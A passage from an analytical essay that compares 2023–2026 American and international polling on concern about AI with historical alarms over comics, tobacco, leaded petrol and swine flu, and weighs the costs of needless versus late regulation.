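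Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the jump happened between the surveys of mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the start of August 2023. Grady and Castro published their forecast between those two surveys. They were right that alarm was rising and that it was near its height, since no later Pew figure for all adults is above 52 per cent.

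The predicted decline has not happened so far. The figure has moved by no more than two points since 2023, which could be chance, as the 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, but it had adopted the present wording by December 2022, so the new wording cannot explain the jump.

Concern about AI therefore meets only half of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's test of volatility, because it erupted suddenly but has not subsided. Grady and Castro's forecast is still hard to refute, because they never said when concern would subside. Their model also allows for "micropanics" during the decline, as ITIF explained, so they could describe almost any new surge as a temporary interruption.

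The campaign against arcade games faded within about two years, the national campaign against comics lasted more than six, and alarm about film took about three decades to fade. Three years without a decline in alarm about AI is therefore long compared with the arcade campaign, but not with the alarm over comics or film.

These dates come from campaigns, hearings and laws, so they show what activists and officials did rather than how worried most adults were. The listeners who wrote to a radio programme about comics in 1948 were not a random sample. Even a good poll from 1954 would cover only one year, and researchers would need answers to the same question from before and after the Code to compare how the two alarms faded. The alarms also differ in that adults in 1954 worried about what comics did to children, whereas many of the adults who worry about AI use it themselves.

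Grady and Castro's explanation, that fear wears off with use, is easier to test than their timing. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Over about the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51 to 52 per cent.

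Regular users think better of AI than adults as a whole. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 51 per cent of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 27 per cent a negative one. Among all adults, 26 per cent expected a positive effect and 47 per cent a negative one. But people who like AI are more likely to use it every week, so this does not show that using AI makes people less worried. If it did, national concern should have fallen as use spread, unless something else was pushing concern up.

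People may have had less chance to get used to AI than to radio. A radio set in 1940 did much the same thing as one in 1935, but AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023, and some of their developers have warned that they could become uncontrollable. Orben's account fits the plateau in concern better than Grady and Castro's does, because she expects people to move on when a newer technology attracts their attention, and none has yet displaced AI. But the polls would show the same plateau if people had good reasons to worry about AI.

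### A dip and a rebound in other polls

Gallup's figures support the forecast more than Pew's do. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose. But the share who saw more harm than good rose again to 39 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 per cent between 2024 and 2026, so growing familiarity did not prevent the rebound.

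Answers to YouGov's question about human extinction followed a similar pattern. In 2023, 46 per cent of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share fell to 37 per cent in March 2025 and rose to 43 per cent that June. Some fears therefore faded for a year or two, as Grady and Castro predicted, but then returned.

Worry about AI has also become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried about this in 2023, compared with 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives in 2026. The growing divide weakens the case for consensus, another item on Goode and Ben-Yehuda's checklist, though a large minority of conservatives are still worried.

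### How the wording changes the answer

In the summer of 2023, Pew found that 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Another poll that summer, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), found that 62 per cent were "somewhat or mostly" on the concerned side and 21 per cent on the excited side. In Pew's survey, which let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 38 per cent chose neither side, compared with 17 per cent in the other poll.

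In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys to see whether the general finding depended on the question. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. One such panel suggested that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3 per cent when it asked a random sample the same question. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, though it weights the answers to match the population, so changes in its results are probably more reliable than their exact level.

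In all five surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the gap varied greatly. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent did, while 39 per cent chose more harm and 9 per cent more good. Quinnipiac University found that 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good, which left few people in between. If the two questions are roughly comparable, many people who give a middle answer lean towards "more good" when they have to choose. Pew's ratio of more than five worried people to every excited one therefore makes the public look more one-sided than it is.

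Results vary even more on questions about extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll that month found that 63 per cent saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In the breakdown given in *Anket*, by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, 17 per cent called the risk almost certain, 20 per cent seriously high and a third moderate. These shares add up to about 70 per cent, not 63, so at least one of the reported figures must be imprecise.

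*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from late May and early June in which only 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction was likely. The three results may all be right. Somebody who puts the chance at one in ten could be concerned about it and call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely.

Changing a poll's wording does not always change the result. In 2023 YouGov suspected that it had influenced people's answers by first asking about a pause in AI development and mentioning "profound risks". It removed those prompts, added the option to answer that AI could not end humanity, and found almost the same level of concern. But when it also asked about other possible causes of extinction, AI ranked fifth out of nine.

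### Concern, importance and panic

Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought it would probably wipe out humanity but did not put it in their top two. The headline's claim that these people "don't care" goes too far, because an issue can matter a great deal to someone and still come third. Many may also doubt that a politician could do anything about it. But people who really expected extinction soon would presumably rank AI above almost everything else, so many of the answers about extinction probably express a vague unease.

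The feelings people report are also fairly mild. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific uses. The 48 per cent who favoured a pause in the Politico poll were agreeing with a statement that AI was already good enough.

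The warnings from AI developers in September 2026 do not seem to have caused most of this alarm. Pew's latest figure of 52 per cent comes from June, before the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In February, between 61 and 65 per cent of each age group told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, 64 per cent of adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Because different pollsters asked these questions, a small change could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

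Labow's results also suggest that concern has had so little political effect because voters who are worried about AI have no obvious party to vote for. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split almost evenly between the two.

### Other countries

Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries found a mixture of concern and excitement about AI, but more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). This pessimism was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). The United States was the third most pessimistic country, with 71 per cent expecting fewer jobs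 (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). The American record may therefore be a poor guide to alarm elsewhere.

Hope and worry can also grow together. In the international surveys summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. The share who said the products made them nervous also rose, to 52 per cent. Many people evidently feel both acceptance and fear, whereas in Grady and Castro's cycle one replaces the other.

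### Why young adults have become more worried

The views of Americans aged 50 to 64 have changed much as Grady and Castro predicted. The share who were more concerned than excited fell every year after 2023, from 59 per cent to 47 per cent in 2026. Many moved to mixed feelings, and only 8 per cent were more excited than concerned in 2026. Over the same period, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 to 55 per cent. These figures are less precise than the national ones because each age group is only part of Pew's sample, but changes of 12 and 13 points are too large to ignore.

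People aged 65 and over are still slightly more likely than the youngest adults to be more concerned than excited about AI, but Pew finds that adults under 30 are more pessimistic about its consequences. In February 2026, 48 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 14 per cent expected a positive one. Between 35 and 39 per cent of each older group expected a negative effect. The gap between the youngest and the oldest is partly due to 21 per cent of those aged 65 and over being unsure, compared with 8 per cent of those under 30. Young adults were also the most likely to think AI would be bad for them personally, at 37 per cent.

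Young adults are familiar with the technology they condemn. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, more than in any other age group, and 31 per cent use them every day. One in five has turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A quarter say chatbots help their creativity, while 20 per cent say they hurt it.

Young people in these polls give their own views of a product they use, unlike in Drotner's media panic, where adults speak for them. But Pew's youngest group starts at 18, so its answers cannot show whether children share their parents' fears about companion chatbots.

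Jobs are a large part of the explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 per cent, while the share among all adults rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found that the share among young people rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked a similar question and found that the share of all adults who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026.

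The age pattern varies between polls and countries. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found younger Americans somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to cut jobs. In most of the 25 countries that Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed, older adults were more concerned than younger ones. In Greece, 59 per cent of those aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. But a European Commission survey found that fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026).

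It is too early to say whether the fear about jobs is out of proportion. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated far fewer jobs than people thought, and that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners might explain some of the weak hiring of young office workers. But Pew asked about the next 20 years, so a count of the jobs lost by 2026 cannot prove the pessimists wrong. People have been less pessimistic about their own work than about jobs nationally. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 31 per cent of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, down from 48 per cent the previous August.

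A 22-year-old who worries about finding a first job has more in common with the American musicians who stopped making records in 1942 than with the parents who campaigned against arcades. The musicians feared for their living, and they returned to the studios because of royalties, not because they had grown used to the phonograph. Young adults already use AI a great deal, so using it more is unlikely to reassure them if they still cannot find work.

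## Why remembered panics are a biased sample

The alarms that people remember as panics are not typical of all alarms, because people call an alarm a panic after deciding that it was exaggerated. They do not use the word for early warnings about tobacco, asbestos or leaded petrol. The many alarms over new media that looked mistaken afterwards therefore do not show that the alarm about AI is likely to be mistaken too. A review of 88 alleged cases of needless health and environmental regulation confirmed only four, although its method made such cases hard to confirm. Still, the fact that needless rules can last for decades is a better argument for restraint than the list of past panics.

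### Alarms that proved right

In January 1954, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers denying there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Three months later, the Senate opened its hearings on comic books. Both industries faced public alarm about their products, but only the alarm over comics became a standard example of a moral panic, because the alarm over cigarettes was justified.

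Suppose there have been 200 alarms, half of them true, and people remember 90 per cent of the false ones as panics but only 10 per cent of the true ones. They then remember 90 false alarms and 10 true ones. Somebody who studies only these 100 might conclude that a new alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the new alarm is typical of all 200, the chance is 50 per cent.

Most remembered panics could be false even if most alarms were true. If 160 of the 200 alarms were true, people would remember 16 of those and 36 of the 40 false ones as panics. About 69 per cent of remembered panics would then be false.

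Nobody knows what share of alarms prove false, and people forget false alarms too. Few now remember the alarm over radio drama. Collections of ignored warnings are also selective. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only missed alarms. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

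Scholars' sympathies also affect which alarms they call panics. Garland observes that sociologists rarely apply the term to a worry they share. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics told a magazine that the American reaction fitted the model in most respects, but they declined to call it a panic. Garland thinks they did not want to appear sceptical amid so much grief. Within a few years other writers were calling the reaction a moral panic. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet but concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

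Cohen accepted that people can ignore or deny even massacres and genocide, and he later studied denial itself. A fair history of public alarm would have to include such failures to react.

### Can anyone measure disproportion?

A list of moral panics includes only exaggerated alarms, so it cannot show that most alarms are exaggerated, just as a list of wrongful convictions cannot show that most convictions are wrongful. Before the list can be used as evidence, someone must measure the harm and the reaction in each case, and some sociologists doubt that this is possible.

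Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders argued in 2002 that the idea of disproportion had so many problems that it was "virtually useless". Injuries and fear cannot be measured in a common unit, and people react to what might happen next and to what they think is wrong, as well as to the damage so far. The criminologist P. J. Waddington had earlier challenged a well-known study that treated alarm about muggings in 1970s Britain as a panic, disputing its reading of the robbery figures and its view of how people ought to respond to violent crime. Slačálek's *Morální panika a její kritici*, a later review of the critics, concludes that science cannot determine what reaction is proportionate.

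Erich Goode, who helped draw up the five-point checklist for moral panics, used the alarm over LSD in the 1960s to defend the concept in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (2008). He accused the concept's critics of contradicting themselves by saying that nobody could compare fear with harm, but also that the fear of LSD was a rational response to the danger.

Goode made the comparison himself, using LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, worse than the Vietnam War. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men on LSD had gone blind from staring at the sun. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a weak study that linked the drug to chromosome damage, and the claim spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 received far less attention. Alcohol caused comparable or greater harm but much less outrage.

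Goode is right that researchers can check individual claims, and that a campaign built on false ones deserves suspicion. The comparison with alcohol is less decisive, because Americans may have worried too little about alcohol rather than too much about LSD. He also lists clues to a panic, such as untrue atrocity stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague". These clues describe how people talk, and people also exaggerate real dangers. The refutation in the LSD case took four years, so it could not have helped anyone in 1968 judge whether the alarm was excessive.

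### When the product changes, or the alarm fades too soon

An alarm may fade because people dealt with the problem. In the late 1970s American scientists worried about nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham but can form cancer-causing nitrosamines. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead made producers use less nitrite and add compounds related to vitamin C that block the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines.

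Two critics of regulation later called the nitrite alarm one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner think it was a well-managed risk. Somebody who remembers only that people kept eating bacon can't easily tell an unfounded scare from a well-managed risk. Defenders of any rule can claim that it prevented a disaster, so they need measurements from before and after. Inspectors had such measurements for bacon, but nobody had them for comic books and crime. Pinball gambling was real, and much of the industry later moved away from it.

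Alarms can also fade while the harm continues. In October 1924, five men died after working with tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted further study. Sales resumed, and a historian listing false alarms in 1930 could reasonably have included this one. For decades, exhaust fumes exposed children around the world to lead, which damages the developing brain. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

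Companies have sometimes delayed an alarm by hiding what they knew. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that asbestos companies were among the first to see the damage to lungs, because their own employees fell ill. They did not publish their findings, since no remedy would have preserved their profits. Tobacco companies paid for research into other causes of lung cancer, including asbestos. Even when that research was sound, it could draw attention away from cigarettes.

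### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested the common complaint that precaution leads governments to regulate imaginary risks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly from a few books critical of health scares, so the list should contain plenty of false alarms.

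They counted a case as a confirmed false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk was absent. The table shows how many cases received each verdict in Hansen and Tickner's fuller account.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
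| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

The other three confirmed cases were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, the refusal to approve irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that turned out to be mild.

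The share of false alarms may be higher than the 5 per cent that four out of 88 suggests. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that alarm is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. If the 32 uncertain cases also proved false, the total would rise to 36, or 41 per cent, and if the 11 unregulated alarms were false as well, it would reach 47, or just over half. It is also very hard to prove that something is harmless. At the time of the review, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

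The 28 "real" risks are open to question too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers had accepted some risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm. In one case they assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil. They also classed as a real risk monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. A real risk can also be tiny. If violent games do make children very slightly more aggressive, that would count as a real risk by the review's standard, but a sociologist might still call the alarm disproportionate.

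Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed ones, but they did not count missed alarms in the same way, so their review cannot establish the ratio. It is better evidence about the people who dismiss alarms, whose lists of supposed false alarms included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and second-hand smoke, all of which proved harmful.

### Are health hazards a fairer comparison for AI?

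Sociologists have distinguished moral panics, in which people disapprove of somebody's conduct, from alarms about risk, in which people fear a physical danger and experts disagree about its size. Garland warns against separating the two too sharply, because an alarm about health often turns into a judgement on how people live. AI provokes both kinds of worry. The complaint that chatbots make pupils lazy resembles the old complaints about comics, while complaints about a data centre's generators are ordinary environmental ones.

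AI resembles asbestos more than comics in one important respect, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about what their products do, whereas anyone could buy a comic and read it. Harm from AI could also build up slowly across a large population, as harm from lead did.

The comparison is poor in other ways. Asbestos stays the same while scientists study it, and they can relate the dose to the damage, but a chatbot changes every few months and gives each user different replies. It also provides information and conversation that people value for their own sake, so restricting it raises questions about free speech that a ban on a petrol additive does not.

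The 1976 swine flu scare may be the closest match for the fear of losing control of AI, because officials had to judge from a small incident whether a catastrophe would follow. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," President Gerald Ford said later. Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

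The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million vaccinations, because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew. A warning can be reasonable and turn out to be wrong, so even a complete count of false alarms would not show how many were unreasonable.

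### Social media as an unsettled case

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) places Facebook in the same cycle of wonder, fear and regulation as the printing press. *The Case Against Social Media* (After Babel, 2026) compares social media companies' behaviour with the tobacco industry's. After Babel is the newsletter of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a leading campaigner for keeping children off social media, so its account of the evidence is an advocate's.

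That evidence is stronger than Wertham's was. In a British study of nearly 11,000 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. That may be because unhappy teenagers use it more, but After Babel also cites a 2025 analysis of 32 experiments in which cutting down on social media reduced symptoms such as depression and anxiety. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that young people's mental health worsened as fast internet spread. Meta's own researchers found in 2020 that people felt less depressed and lonely after a week without Facebook or Instagram.

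None of this is conclusive. The experiments mostly studied young adults for a week or two, and people who know they have given something up may expect to feel better. Fast internet also brings games, films and pornography. The juries that found against social media companies in March 2026 judged particular conduct, not the average effect on teenagers.

In their separate review of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also explain why short experiments may miss serious harm. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a trial of that length would make smoking look beneficial. This is a good reason not to treat a weak result as reassurance. But people could use the same argument to defend any alarm indefinitely, so anyone who relies on it should say what result would change their mind. Until there is better evidence, social media belongs with neither comics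 nor tobacco, and it cannot help predict how the alarm about AI will end.

### The case for restraint

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that laws written for one technology do damage even when the fear behind them is sincere. This is a stronger argument than the claim that past fears were silly. The Catholic Church at first praised printing as a "divine art", but when Protestants used it to spread their ideas, the Church required approval for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and punished offenders with fines, prison and mutilation. Both said these controls protected the public.

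The damage from modern rules can be harder to see. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and they may write a rule around an early version that soon becomes obsolete. Agencies then find the rule slow and legally risky to update. Like Sacks, Dickinson expects large companies to shape the rules and small ones to struggle with them. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

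Dickinson thinks existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts can deal with most harms from AI. The lawsuits over companion chatbots give him some support, since they rest mainly on general rules of this kind. He accepts that new law is sometimes necessary, but wants it to be rare, modest and general.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that policy guided by fear of hypothetical worst cases makes innovation less likely and sacrifices the "freedom to experiment". Historians can count the people who died because a rule came too late, but not the medicines or businesses that never existed because a rule came too early. Histories of regulation may therefore make caution look less harmful than it was.

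However, Dickinson's examples are selective. He cites printing, novels, magazines and comics, but a history of lead, tobacco and asbestos would suggest the opposite lesson. General law also usually acts only after the harm has occurred, and the asbestos case shows that victims may need evidence that the company is hiding from them.

### Needless rules and late rules

Whether to act now or wait depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *N* the harm from a needless rule, and *L* the harm from waiting if the alarm is true. If a rule would prevent that harm, acting now is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*. If waiting would do nine times as much harm as a needless rule, it makes sense to act on any alarm with more than a 10 per cent chance of being true. If a needless rule would do nine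 times as much harm as waiting, the chance must exceed 90 per cent.

Even an unbiased history of alarms would help us estimate only *p*. Scientists are also used to guarding against one of the two mistakes, false claims of harm. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that this is appropriate in pure science, but that the choice is different when people's welfare is at stake. The formula can also mislead when *L* is the end of civilisation, because even a tiny *p* then seems to justify almost any rule. That result is unreliable when both numbers are guesses.

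Hansen and Tickner say that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but their own cases show that this is only sometimes true. Officials learned within a year that swine flu had not returned, because the flu season came and went. By contrast, regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving other irradiated foods until 1983. The warning on saccharin lasted 23 years, until Congress removed it in 2000. Bans last longest when no event tests them, and a ban can prevent the experience that would show it to be unnecessary. New York's ban on pinball, for example, limited what the city could learn about the effects of legal pinball.

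A needless rule does less damage when people have a good substitute. Food producers could reduce contamination through better hygiene instead of irradiation, but most comic book publishers had no good substitute for the Code's seal.

Legislators can still pass a law late, but they cannot always repair the harm already done. Asbestos fibres stay in the lungs and can cause cancer decades later. A fake nude image may keep circulating after the app that made it has closed. A pupil who learned less about fractions for a term because a chatbot did the homework can probably catch up, so a school has more time to find out whether it needs a ban.

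Some precautions are also much easier to undo than others. In 1976 one government adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others reasonably objected that distributing it would then take too long, but storage would have spared millions of people an unnecessary injection. Letting outside evaluators into AI companies is a similar preparation. A government could end the inspections fairly easily if the danger proved small, whereas a licensing system might by then have permanently driven out small companies.
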